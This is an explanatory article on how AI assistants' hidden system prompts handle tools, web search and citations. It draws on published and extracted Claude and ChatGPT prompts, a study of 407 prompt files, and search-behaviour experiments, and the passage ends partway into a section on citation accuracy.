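# Tool, search and image-generation instructions in the system prompts of AI assistants

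## What an assistant is told before the user writes

A system prompt is the text that a company or developer places before a user's first message to an AI assistant. Users usually never see it. In large commercial assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, it can run to thousands of words and cover today's date, how to answer someone in distress, and how long a quotation from a news article can be. A large part of it concerns tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a file editor or an image generator, that the model can call. Tool instructions are all the text about when and how to use tools. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, also have system prompts, but with a different set of tools.

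### A model continues a text

A language model takes a text and produces a likely continuation. The software developer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". A chat works the same way with a longer text. The company's software formats the conversation as a script with labelled speakers, ending where the assistant's next line should begin, and the model fills in that line. The model keeps no memory between replies, so the software sends the whole script again each time.

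The company's instructions come first in the text the model receives. OpenAI has published Harmony, the raw format it uses for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. In its example, OpenAI first tells the model that it is ChatGPT and gives the date at which its knowledge ends and the current date. Next come a developer's instruction to always answer in riddles and the definitions of two tools, one for the user's location and one for the weather. The user's question, seven words about the weather in San Francisco, comes after all of this. If the model follows the developer's instruction, the user gets a riddle and has no way of knowing why.

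### The layers

Seven things shape an answer, and all but the first are stretches of this one text. Roughly in order:

1. Training, which changes the model itself. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that appeared nowhere in the system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training and later published it, at over 35,000 tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). Training covers tools as well. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own standard tools for jobs like editing files, so Claude handles these more reliably than a developer's homemade equivalents.
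2. The core behaviour prompt, with general instructions on identity, tone and conduct. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps put one at the start of every conversation, as Anthropic's *System prompts* explains.
3. Tool definitions. Each gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters that a request must fill in. Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks a detailed description as by far the most important factor in how well a tool works, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each.
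4. Blocks for particular features. Claude's "artifacts" feature, for instance, displays small working programs beside the chat. In a copy of the 2025 prompt that outsiders extracted, Anthropic forbade these programs to store data in the browser, because the artifact window did not support it, and listed the only code libraries they could use. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, points out that the list was wrong: at least one other library worked.
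5. The user's own settings and files. The writing "styles" that Claude users could pick from a menu were further text in the prompt. In a coding agent this layer includes project files such as AGENTS.md, from which the agent may learn which command runs the tests, an example from Sebastian Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*.
6. The user's message.
7. Tool results, meaning whatever text the tools send back. It joins the script after the message and bears on everything the model writes from then on.

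The order of instructions and tool definitions varies by product. According to Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI's server puts its own system message first in Codex, then the tool definitions, then the general instructions. The permission rules, the user's standing instructions, a note on the current folder and the user's message follow in that order. In the Harmony example, the developer's instructions come before the tools.

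OpenAI gives every item a role, separate from its position, that sets how much weight the model should put on it. The roles, from highest to lowest, are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex sends its permission rules as "developer" and the user's standing instructions as "user". A programmer's project file therefore has the same nominal rank as a chat message, and a lower one than OpenAI's rules.

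### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Will I need an umbrella here in Bergen tomorrow?", and the product's only tool is a forecast service.

1. The prompt already contains a definition of a tool named `get_forecast`. Its description reads: "Returns the forecast for one city on one day. Use it for any question about coming weather. It has no data on past weather." It has two required parameters, `city` and `day`.
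2. The model continues the script. Instead of an answer it writes a request in a fixed format, `get_forecast(city="Bergen", day="tomorrow")`, and stops there.
3. The harness, which is the program around the model that assembles its prompt and runs its tool calls, picks the request out of the model's output and sends it to the forecast service.
4. The service returns "rain from 10:00, 9 °C". The harness adds this line to the end of the script and sends the entire script to the model again.
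5. The model now continues a text that contains the forecast, and writes: "Yes, it should start raining at about ten."

The model only wrote a request, and ordinary code carried it out. If one result is not enough, the model writes another request and steps 2 to 4 repeat. Bolin notes that a coding agent could make hundreds of calls before it replies. The code may run on the developer's machines or on the AI company's. Anthropic runs Claude's web search on its own servers and limits the number of rounds, and an app that uses it receives only the finished answer and a log of the searches.

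The prompt's wording can determine whether step 2 happens at all. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says that Claude will call tools more often if the prompt lightly instructs it to investigate with them before responding, and more often still if the prompt orders it to "always call a tool first". The guide also warns that Claude models handle missing details differently. If the user in Bergen had not named the city, some models might have asked for it, while others, particularly the Sonnet models, might have guessed. The guess in Anthropic's example is New York, which would have given the user a confident forecast for the wrong continent. An extra sentence in the prompt might have prevented this.

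The loop may also explain an instruction in the extracted Claude 4 prompt that made Willison laugh, where Anthropic tells the model not to thank the user for search results. On Anthropic's programming interface, results from a developer's own tools reach the model in a message labeled as the user's. If the app worked similarly, a model trained to be polite could easily have thanked the user for search results the user hadn't sent.

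### The same model in an app and through the programming interface

Anyone can use most commercial models through the company's app or through its API, the programming interface on which developers build their own products. Only the app includes the company's core prompt and feature blocks, and Anthropic states that its updates to the app's prompt do not apply to the API.

In May 2025, Anthropic's system prompt for the Claude app identified the model as Claude Opus 4, from the Claude 4 family. When Willison asked the model through the API, with no system prompt, what model it was, it replied that it was Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, but gave no version or family. This is only one reply, and Willison did not publish an answer from the app for comparison. Still, it is hard to doubt that the missing system prompt explains the omission, since the app's prompt explicitly included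 those details.

Much stays the same across the two routes. Willison also asked Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released alongside Opus 4, how many Rs there are in "strawberry", and it answered correctly both times. It failed both times on a riddle altered so that the usual answer no longer fitted. The app's prompt made no visible difference to these results, so they probably come from the model itself.

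When a developer supplies a tool through the API, Anthropic also adds a short prompt on how to write a tool call. It is 286 tokens long for Claude Opus 5.5 and was 675 for Opus 4.7. The app's system prompt can vary with the user's settings. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amanda Askell of Anthropic says that switching artifacts on changes the system prompt and so changes Claude's behaviour a little. When artifacts became the default, Askell suggested that people who missed the old Claude try turning them off. But replies also vary by chance, and people notice the bad ones. Askell had looked into complaints that Claude was getting worse and found cases where neither the model nor the prompt had changed.

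### Why companies write instructions instead of retraining

Askell says a system prompt is easy to revise and can patch a fault that turns up after training. This is faster than fixing the fault through training, but less robust. For example, Claude at one point began nearly every reply with "Certainly". Anthropic banned the word in the system prompt, along with several substitutes, because the model would otherwise have switched to another pleasantry. Later training removed the habit, and Anthropic deleted the ban.

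OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. While training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, the company had unknowingly rewarded mentions of such creatures, and the habit spread to replies outside that personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause. Retraining would have been slow and expensive, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to Codex's prompt.

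Drew Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, found that several such patches in the Claude 3.7 prompt were gone from Claude 4's. Breunig thinks this is "almost certainly" because Anthropic had dealt with the faults in training. The Claude 4 prompt also had a new instruction not to open a reply with flattery, which Breunig reads as a late reaction to an embarrassing episode of flattery in OpenAI's ChatGPT about a month earlier. That is a guess about motive, but the dates fit. Anthropic has continued to add patches, and Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, points to a new line telling Claude to avoid "genuinely" and "honestly".

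Developers can give the same model different prompt text in different products, such as rules about tone in a chat app and rules about files in a coding agent. Training a separate model for every setting would be impractical.

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make the model less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, it worsened the code that three models wrote, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. This was one of three faults behind weeks of complaints that "Claude" had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) stresses that all three faults were in the harness, not the models.

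*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) found that most of the text in 407 leaked prompts is operational, and the search instructions alone took 6,471 tokens in the copy of Claude 4's prompt that Willison measured. Since the harness sends the full script at every step, the model receives all of this text again with every tool call. The text takes up room in the limited amount that a model can handle at once, and developers pay for it. Providers reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation when the opening of the script has not changed, but the match must be exact. Bolin describes an early bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse.

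A long prompt can also distract the model from a short question. Willison observes that models tend to talk about whatever is in their prompt, so when Anthropic told Claude 4 who won the 2024 US election, it also had to tell the model not to bring this up unprompted. Companies have recently begun to shorten their prompts. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Anthropic engineer Tariq Shihipar, who links the cut to the newer Fable 5 models and says that examples now tend to constrain them. OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-5.5* likewise recommends starting over with the smallest prompt that works.

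The last drawback is that an instruction works only as far as the model follows it. Askell writes "never" in capitals in the hope that a habit will then show up a couple of percent of the time rather than 20 or 30 percent. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that an absolute prohibition in a prompt makes a habit rarer without eliminating it. Following an instruction can also cause problems. Anthropic long used Claude's prompt to discourage bullet points without giving a reason, and Breunig partly blames that rule for replies that read like bulleted lists squeezed into dense paragraphs. An instruction also can't give a model an ability it lacks. When Willison gave Claude Sonnet 4 the advice on altered riddles from the Claude 3.7 prompt and asked the riddle again, the model still needed repeated prodding.

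A harness can enforce some rules more reliably than a prompt can, because it is code. Before running a tool call, it can check that the tool exists, that the file is inside the project and that the user has approved the action, and block the call if any check fails. Such checks can't determine whether a search was worth making or a summary was too long, so companies cover those in the prompt.

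## How much of the hidden text is about tools, and how well it is known

Companies publish only some of the text they give their models. Outsiders piece together the rest from open-source code and prompts extracted from running products. These sources vary in coverage and reliability.

Published prompts are reliable but limited in what they cover. Anthropic publishes the Claude apps' prompt and dates each version, so readers can be sure of the wording and follow how it changes. But Anthropic calls these the "core" prompts, and they apply only to the chat apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, regrets that Anthropic does not also publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work.

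Open-source programs, such as the coding agent Cline and its offshoot RooCode, let anyone read the exact text they send, including tool definitions. The code doesn't show text that a company's server adds later, such as the system message that OpenAI's server places first in Codex. Reading code is also little help with the big chat apps, because their code is private.

Extracted prompts cover the most ground, including the tool text of ChatGPT and Claude, but they are the least certain source. A copy may be incomplete, reworded or wrongly dated, and it may depend on which features were switched on at the time. Still, they are the only source for some details. Breunig compared extracted prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and found a change in a rule on searching. Anthropic had replaced the suggested numbers of tool calls for easy, medium and hard questions with an instruction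 to make as many as the answer needs. Anthropic's published prompts contain neither version of the rule.

### What 407 prompts contain

*Configuration, Not Conscience*, by Constantinos Patsakis and two colleagues at the University of Piraeus, attempts to measure these texts in bulk. In June and July 2026 they gathered 407 files, covering 62 companies, from four public collections. Anthropic had published 31 of the files itself, and outsiders had extracted or reconstructed the other 376.

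To find out what the prompts were about, Patsakis and colleagues wrote a program that cuts each one into blocks of roughly a paragraph. It assigns each block to whichever of eight groups has the typical vocabulary that matches best. The whole block counts toward that group, so a paragraph that is mostly about web search but ends with a sentence on copyright counts entirely as tool text.

| Group | Share of classified words |
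|---|---|
| Tools and protocol | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal and copyright | 2.1% |
| Guarding against instructions hidden in outside text | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

In coding agents and other autonomous agents, text about tools made up more than 80% of the words. The pattern extends to chat assistants. The true share may be higher, because the count leaves out both the tool documentation that comes with Claude Code and files that consisted only of tool definitions in code form.

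The classifier makes a lot of mistakes. When Patsakis and colleagues checked 48 blocks, six from each group, it had placed 35 (73%) correctly, including four of the six tool blocks and four of the six safety policy blocks. They used an automatic keyword method for the check, with no independent human reader, and six blocks per group are far too few for a precise error rate. The ranking is still much more reliable than the figure of 58%. If a third of the words labelled as tool text belonged elsewhere, tools would still account for about 39%, three times the share of the next group, without counting any tool text that the classifier had wrongly put in other groups.

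Breunig looked more closely at a single text, a Claude prompt that an outsider extracted in May 2025, and also found that most of it was about tools. The prompt had 16,739 words, and nearly 80% of them concerned tools. The description of one tool, for searching Google Drive, ran to more than 1,700 words. Some of the tool text was in the definitions and some in separate sections. Breunig suggests, plausibly, that the definitions hold what any program using the tool would need, while the other sections hold what applies only to the chat app. Breunig compared the Claude prompt with the ChatGPT prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini model, which had 2,218 words.

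Patsakis and colleagues also ran a standard readability program over the whole collection. Difficult words made up about 30% of the short prompts but 15% of the longest. They take this as a sign that the extra length is mostly repetitive text about tools in plain vocabulary. The result is consistent with that explanation, although other kinds of repetitive text would produce it too.

The prompts also emphasize tool use 11.4 times as often as harmful content. Patsakis and colleagues found 4,725 lines with words such as CRITICAL, NEVER or MUST NOT. Of these, 639 were about using tools, 478 about handling files and code, 468 about formatting, and 56 about harmful content.

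The count by Patsakis and colleagues is good evidence of what companies need prompts for, but it doesn't reliably show what they value or mean that they care eleven times as much about tools. Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, whereas a model can't learn from training which tools a particular product will have. Emphasis may also reflect a mistake that a model keeps making, as with the "never" that Askell puts in capitals. And as Patsakis and colleagues point out, one calmly worded sentence can set an entire safety policy.

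### The published and extracted Claude prompts compared

The collections include two versions of the system prompt for each of five Claude models: one that Anthropic published and one that outsiders extracted. Patsakis and colleagues compared each pair.

| Model | Extracted, words | Published, words | Ratio | Published text found in the extracted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 24,784 | 3,344 | 7.4 | 94% |
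| Fable 5 | 17,501 | 2,677 | 6.5 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 14,190 | 2,819 | 5.0 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 21,177 | 3,678 | 5.8 | 76% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 23,425 | 2,882 | 8.1 | 38% |
| Average | 20,215 | 3,080 | 6.6 | 76% |

On average, tools take up 17.1% of the published text and 57.2% of the extracted text, while safety policy drops from 34.5% to 8.9%. Someone who read only the published prompts would think Claude's instructions were mainly about safety.

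The full extracted prompt has more text about safety than the published one, although safety makes up a smaller percentage of it. Multiplying the percentages by the average lengths gives roughly 1,060 words on safety in the published version and 1,800 in the extracted one. Tool text grows from about 530 words to 11,600. The Google Drive description that Breunig found was three times as long as all the tool text in an average published prompt.

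The last column of the table shows what Patsakis and colleagues call 5-gram containment, the percentage of runs of five consecutive words in the published prompt that also occur anywhere in the extracted one. The sentence "Claude never uses bullet points when declining a task" has five such runs. If the extracted copy had "while" instead of "when", only the first run would match and the sentence would score 20%. Because one changed word can prevent several runs from matching, a score of 88% or 94% means that long stretches are identical. Extra text in the extracted copy doesn't lower the score, because the score counts only runs from the published prompt.

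Containment is between 76% and 94% for four of the five models, but only 38% for Sonnet 4.6. The extracted Sonnet prompt shares less wording with its own published version than some products share with other companies' products. By the same kind of measure, RooCode and Cline share 54%, and the browser assistants of Anthropic and Perplexity share 40%. Patsakis and colleagues flag the Sonnet result without explaining it. The extracted copy might come from another date, or someone might have reconstructed it from a loose paraphrase. The collections hold at least two files for Sonnet 4.6, so a different copy might have scored higher. The main finding doesn't depend on this pair. Without it, average containment rises to 86%, and the extracted prompts are still about six times as long as the published ones.

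High containment shows that an extracted copy is accurate where it can be checked against published text, but it doesn't show that the 17,000 or so words with no published counterpart are accurate. A forger could paste in Anthropic's published text and invent the rest, although this is unlikely given how much working detail about tools they would have to invent. A more realistic concern is that the copy is genuine but has gaps, or comes from a session with unusual features switched on.

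Readers can repeat the check on a small scale with a later model. The section on bullet points that Breunig quotes from the extracted Fable 5.1 prompt matches Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) word for word, and both lack a full stop after the same sentence. The two texts clearly share an origin, but whoever compiled the extracted file could have copied this part from Anthropic's website.

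All five pairs come from Anthropic because none of the four collections has a comparable dated archive from another company. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that OpenAI's and Google's full prompts have the same balance. Patsakis and colleagues counted words and did not test any model, and a prompt can describe a tool that was never switched on. Their paper therefore does not show how much these texts change what an assistant does.

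### Contradictions and outdated references

Long prompts that many people revise are hard to keep consistent. Patsakis and colleagues searched 407 prompt files for conflicting instructions. They found that 286 files called for both brevity and length or thoroughness. In 116, a ban on lists appeared alongside a requirement for lists, tables or similar formatting, and 85 had instructions both to ask the user clarifying questions and not to ask them.

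Most of these 286 files may contain no real contradiction. In the Claude 4 prompt, for example, Anthropic asked for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones, which is consistent. The program only detects that both kinds of language occur in the same file, and nobody has counted how many of the files contain real contradictions, though the prompts of some coding agents do.

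References that go out of date are a clearer problem. Patsakis and colleagues counted web addresses, dates, version numbers, model names and links to code libraries, any of which can become wrong while the prompt stays the same. Claude Cowork's 34,900-word prompt had the most, 922. Updating them is less work than that total suggests, because 753 were mentions of just 15 model names, but someone at Anthropic still has to find and update every mention.

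The extracted Claude 4 prompt had an error of this kind in its list of code libraries for artifacts. The list left out Pyodide, which runs Python inside a web browser, although Pyodide worked in artifacts and Willison had already used it there. A model that followed the prompt would have refused to use Pyodide, and the user would probably have assumed that the product didn't support it. The same list specified an old release of Three.js, a 3D graphics library, and warned against using a shape that only a later release offers. If Anthropic had upgraded the library and forgotten to remove the warning, Claude would have kept avoiding the shape for no reason.

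Anthropic's published text has a milder example, and its wording is not in doubt. Some questions that users ask Fable 5 go to another model, Opus 5, for safety reasons. In the Opus 5 prompt of 24 July 2026, Anthropic explains that users may find this confusing because "it's very recent!" *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the phrase was still there on 9 November. By then Anthropic had edited the sentence before it twice to add the names of newer models.

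### Why extracted prompts exaggerate change

Extracted prompts are a poor guide to how fast the instructions change. Patsakis and colleagues counted the words added or removed from one version to the next. The average was 1,319 for Anthropic's published Sonnet prompts and 1,424 for its published Opus prompts, but 15,049 for a series of extracted Claude prompts covering a similar period.

Some of that difference must come from the copying. If one copy includes the tool definitions and the next does not, thousands of words seem to vanish, even if Anthropic has changed nothing. Patsakis and colleagues therefore treat the series as evidence of how unstable the copies are. But the two series also cover different text. Most of the changes in the extracted copies are in the tool and legal sections, which Anthropic mostly doesn't publish, and companies may well revise those more often than the rest.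 The true rate of change is unknown and could be a good deal higher than the published prompts suggest.

*Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (November 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, has the same problem on a larger scale. It describes an extracted text of 953,659 characters for Claude Fable 5.2, whose published prompt has 31,881. The article concludes that Anthropic had released under 3.4% of the instructions, and that the full prompt had grown almost eightfold from Fable 5's 120,000 characters.

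Both comparisons are weak. The extracted text reportedly came from Claude Code, while the published prompt belongs to the chat apps. The Fable 5 figure also seems to describe a chat prompt, since 120,000 characters is about the length of the 17,501 words in the Patsakis comparison. The eightfold growth would then be mostly a difference between two products. That growth is also hard to reconcile with the 80% cut to Claude Code's prompt that The Decoder reported. One possible explanation is that the file includes material that Claude reads only when a task requires it. About 428,000 of its characters are manuals for particular jobs, such as booking a restaurant table by phone, and another 330,000 or so define 128 tools. Together these make up nearly 80% of the text, which is consistent with the other evidence about what these prompts mostly contain. Anthropic has not confirmed that the file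 is genuine.

### Rules missing from the published prompt

Published prompts can also mislead readers about what has changed. In the published prompt for Fable 5, Anthropic allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, using a tool called `end_conversation`. The Fable 5.1 prompt, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, doesn't mention the tool and instead has a passage about staying helpful and self-respecting when someone is rude. This can make it look as if Anthropic dropped the procedure, and an OpenAI model that Willison uses to summarize such changes treated the new passage as a replacement for the procedure.

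Willison then asked Fable 5.1 about the tool. It said it could end a chat if the user asked for this and confirmed that they understood it was permanent, or as a last resort against persistent abuse, after several attempts to change the subject and a clear warning. When Willison pressed it on where these rules came from, Fable 5.1 answered that the core prompt was only the first part of its instructions. It said that further blocks followed, depending on which features were on, and that these covered ending conversations, memory, web search and citation, and artifacts and files.

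A model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself, because models can make things up or repeat something from their training, but there are good reasons to believe this one. The rules Fable 5.1 gave are more specific than the one in the published Fable 5 prompt and partly different from it, so the model wasn't simply reciting the old text. Its list of blocks also resembles what outsiders have found in extracted Claude prompts since 2025, and Anthropic's own word "core" implies there is more. Willison concluded that crucial parts of the prompt were still unpublished. The exact wording of the missing block is less certain, since this exchange contains only the model's paraphrase of it.

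Anthropic's newer published prompts leave out the same things. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 adds passages on medicine doses for children and on helping people decide how to vote, but it still has no tool definitions, general search rules or section on ending conversations. The newer prompts do contain a few instructions about tools. For a child's medicine, Anthropic tells Claude to look up the product's label if web search is available, and otherwise not to give a dose from memory. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells the model to end a series of tool calls by stating the answer, because "Done." alone is not a reply. Both prompts list web search, artifacts and memory among the features that users can switch on, but leave out the accompanying instructions.

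## Web search: when the assistant searches and how it cites

An assistant with a search tool can answer from its training, answer from its training and offer to search, or search straight away. Companies steer this choice with instructions, and users notice at once whether the assistant looked anything up. Anthropic leaves most of its search rules out of the prompts it publishes. Between May 2025 and April 2026, it made its instructions for Claude to search much stronger.

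### Claude 4's search rules

In the 6,471 tokens of search instructions that Willison measured in the extracted Claude 4 prompt of May 2025, Anthropic told the model to search only if the information was newer than its training data, the topic was changing quickly, or the question called for live data. The detailed rules worked roughly like this:

1. For stable facts, answer from training. A list of questions that should never lead to a search included how to write a loop in Python, a simple explanation of special relativity, when the US Constitution was signed, and "hey what's up".
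2. For time-sensitive topics, or when the user explicitly wants current information, search immediately.
3. If the need for a search is unclear, answer and offer to search.
4. For research questions, make 2 to 20 tool calls: 2 to 4 for a simple comparison, 5 to 9 for an analysis of several sources, and 10 or more for a report or a detailed strategy.
5. If the user writes "deep dive", "comprehensive", "analyze" or one of a few similar words in a complex question, make at least five calls.

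Tool calls include web searches, opening a page, and looking through the user's email or company files. Anthropic wanted at least three calls for any question that needed both the web and the user's own files, and gave "our" and "my" as typical clues. For an example question in the prompt about the Federal Reserve's next interest rate decision, Anthropic suggested about five searches and reading one full page. For a long question comparing the user's company with the Nasdaq 100, it suggested 15 to 20 calls.

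The rules seem to contradict each other. Willison's examples from the never-search list include "current events (what's the latest news)", but the second rule calls for an immediate search on such questions. Anthropic could have made the error, or someone could have introduced it when copying the text. A model that followed the list literally would have answered a question about today's news from training data that was months old.

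Under the "deep dive" rule, the number of searches depends on the user's wording as well as on how hard the question is. A request for a "comprehensive" comparison of two toasters might get five or more calls, while a harder question in plain words might get two. Willison compares the rule to "ultrathink", a magic word for Claude Code. A user who doesn't know the rule may reasonably conclude from a long list of searches that the assistant found the question difficult and was being careful, when it was only following an instruction about a word.

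Anthropic later loosened these rules. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it dropped the budgets of one call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. Breunig suspects the older model followed the numbers too literally, but also suggests the newer one may have better judgement or extra training on this task. The prompt text alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Asking for a "deep dive" may no longer guarantee five calls.

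### Claude Opus 4.7: search even when confident

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. An extracted copy of its prompt, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), has a new kind of rule near the top, in a block named `search_first`. Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, and "confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search." The examples are who holds a role, what something costs, whether a law still applies and what is newest in a category. For these questions, Claude is no longer supposed to answer from memory and offer to check, an option it had in 2025.

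This makes sense because a model's confidence in a fact is a poor indicator of whether the fact is still current. A model can give a prime minister's name with high confidence because thousands of training documents repeated it, even though all of them may predate the last election.

Anthropic also applies the search rule to deaths, elections and major incidents, and to present-tense questions that look settled, such as whether a country is democratic. The model should also use the right year in its queries, because a search for "latest iPhone 2025" in 2026 would return old results.

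Suppose a user asks, "Who is the prime minister of Norway?" The answer the user should get depends on the wording in force:

| Wording | Where it comes from | What Claude should do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, May 2025 | Extracted | Answer, search, or answer and offer to search, depending on whether it treats the office as stable, time-sensitive or unclear |
| Opus 4.7, April to May 2026 | Extracted | Search first, then answer |
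| Opus 4.7, 9 November 2026 | Published | Give the name from training, warn that it may be outdated, and point to web search |

The last two rows concern the same model but seem to conflict, probably because the app swaps one passage for another when the user turns web search on or off. In the published wording, from *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), Anthropic tells Claude to suggest "enabling web search", which only makes sense if search is off. Anthropic has published both kinds of wording before. It told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for current news without asking permission, and told Claude Haiku 4.5 to give what it knew and mention that the user could turn search on.

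If that is right, many answers are apologetic because Anthropic has told the model to warn that "this may be outdated" when search is off, even when the name it gives is correct. A user may read the warning as a sign that the model is ignorant or poorly made.

The extracted wording is fairly reliable, since a second copy, in the unsigned comparison *Claude Opus 4.7*, has the same `search_first` text word for word. Two people seem to have extracted the prompt at different times. The second copy is dated 17 April 2026, while the first has 4 May in its text, despite a label saying 22 April. The first also includes an instruction about reading skill files, the manuals for particular jobs, that the second lacks. Anthropic's published prompt from November has much the same instruction. The unsigned comparison marks the `search_first` block as new, but it compares Opus 4.7 with the smaller Sonnet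 4.6, so Opus 4.6 may already have had something similar.

The published prompt has no `search_first` block. The closest published change reported in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) is Anthropic's much milder instruction that Claude use an available tool, such as search, to fill in missing details before asking the user about them.

Newer published prompts follow the same pattern. Anthropic's Opus 5 prompt, dated 9 November 2026, has the same rule for office holders as the published Opus 4.7 prompt. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude to say so when it can't verify a web address, figure or name. Neither prompt shows whether the newer models still have to search first when search is on.

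Even less is certain about ChatGPT's search rules. Willison noted in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish its chat products' prompts, so outsiders have only extracted copies of ChatGPT's. Researchers have used some of these copies in an experiment.

### How much the instructions change

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how often four models searched the web when given the same 1,000 user messages through their companies' APIs. GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 140 messages, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 584, Grok-4.3 to 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 825. The API leaves out the Claude app's instructions, so Sonnet's high search rate probably comes from its training or from the search tool's standard description.

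They then took the search rules from the extracted prompts of three OpenAI models, gave each model the rules written for the others, and ran the same 1,000 messages again.

| Model | Searches with GPT-5.3-chat's rules | With GPT-4.1-mini's rules | With o4-mini's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Both the instructions and the model affected the number of searches, but in this test the model mattered more. Each row of the table is one model, and each column is one set of instructions. o4-mini made a quarter fewer searches with GPT-5.3-chat's rules than with its own, but it still made at least 478 whichever rules it had. GPT-5.3-chat made at most 169.

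The experiment probably understates how much effect instructions can have. The three sets of rules came from one company, and the researchers added them as developer messages, which rank below OpenAI's own system message. They did not test anything as blunt as the `search_first` block. A model told to search before answering every question about the present might behave very differently from one given a mild preference.

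Amani and colleagues also tested whether searching improved answers. For the messages where a model had chosen to search, they reran the model with search disabled, and another model rated both sets of answers from 1 to 5. Without search, GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score fell from 3.50 to 2.81, and the scores of Grok and DeepSeek also fell. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 3.29 to 3.41, and its answers were more relevant but a little less complete. The ratings are rough, since the rating model came within one point of human raters only 67% to 77% of the time, and Claude's difference is small. Still, a model that searches for 825 out of 1,000 messages could probably have answered many of them just as well without searching.

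The models' answers scored higher when they chose not to search than when they searched, with factuality averages between 3.85 and 4.42 for the unsearched answers. Those questions were presumably easier, so the difference doesn't mean that searching makes answers worse. A model that answers without searching often already knows enough, so users have little reason to treat its answer as a guess.

The number of searches a user sees also depends on the product. Amani and colleagues studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users and found that ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time over more rounds. Through the API, only GPT-5.3 still sent several at once. The researchers think the likely cause is different harness instructions, so a higher number of queries in one product than in another may not mean a more careful search.

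### How a claim gets its link

When the assistant does search, it also has to show where its claims come from. In extracted copies of Claude's prompt, Anthropic uses a numbering scheme:

1. The harness numbers each search result and each sentence within it before passing the text to the model.
2. The model wraps every claim it takes from the results in a pair of tags. The opening tag contains the numbers of the sentences that support the claim.
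3. The app hides the tags and shows a link to the source instead.

This way the model never has to write out a web address, so it has less opportunity to invent one. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT instead return citations to outside software as separate data fields, while Gemini embeds them in the text, from which the software has to extract them.

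Suppose a user asks when a local museum reopened and how much entry costs. The first search result, the museum's website, begins: "The museum reopened on 3 May. Entry is free on Sundays." The second, a newspaper article, begins: "The repairs took two years. Adult tickets cost €12." The model writes: "The museum reopened on 3 May after two years of repairs. Entry is free."

| Claim | Tag | Does the cited sentence support it? |
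|---|---|---|
| The museum reopened on 3 May | Result 1, sentence 1 | Yes |
| The repairs took two years | None | The newspaper supports it, but the user sees no link |
| Entry is free | Result 1, sentence 2 | Only on Sundays |

The third claim is the dangerous one because the link works, it leads to the museum's own website, and the page is about admission. A user who glances at the page will probably accept the claim and then have to pay €12 on a Tuesday. The app can easily check that the first result has a second sentence, but a person or another model has to read both the sentence and the claim to find out whether one supports the other.

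A better answer would say that adults pay €12 except on Sundays and cite both sources. This answer could match its sources and still be wrong if the newspaper article were three years old and the price had gone up.

Claims without a link are hard to interpret too. In the Claude 4 rules, Anthropic told the model to leave out a source it wasn't confident about instead of making one up. In the extracted Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic requires citations for search results and documents but not for what Claude remembers from earlier chats. An unlinked sentence could therefore come from training, from an earlier chat or from a search result that the model didn't cite. Amani and colleagues found that, in real use, a noticeable share of claims matched pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite.

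### Whether the sources support the claims

*DeepTRACE* (2025) audited public AI search products, including Perplexity and Bing Copilot, as they stood on 27 August 2025. Three search engines had citation accuracy between 40% and 68%, with frequent misattribution. They also typically cited only some of the evidence available to them.

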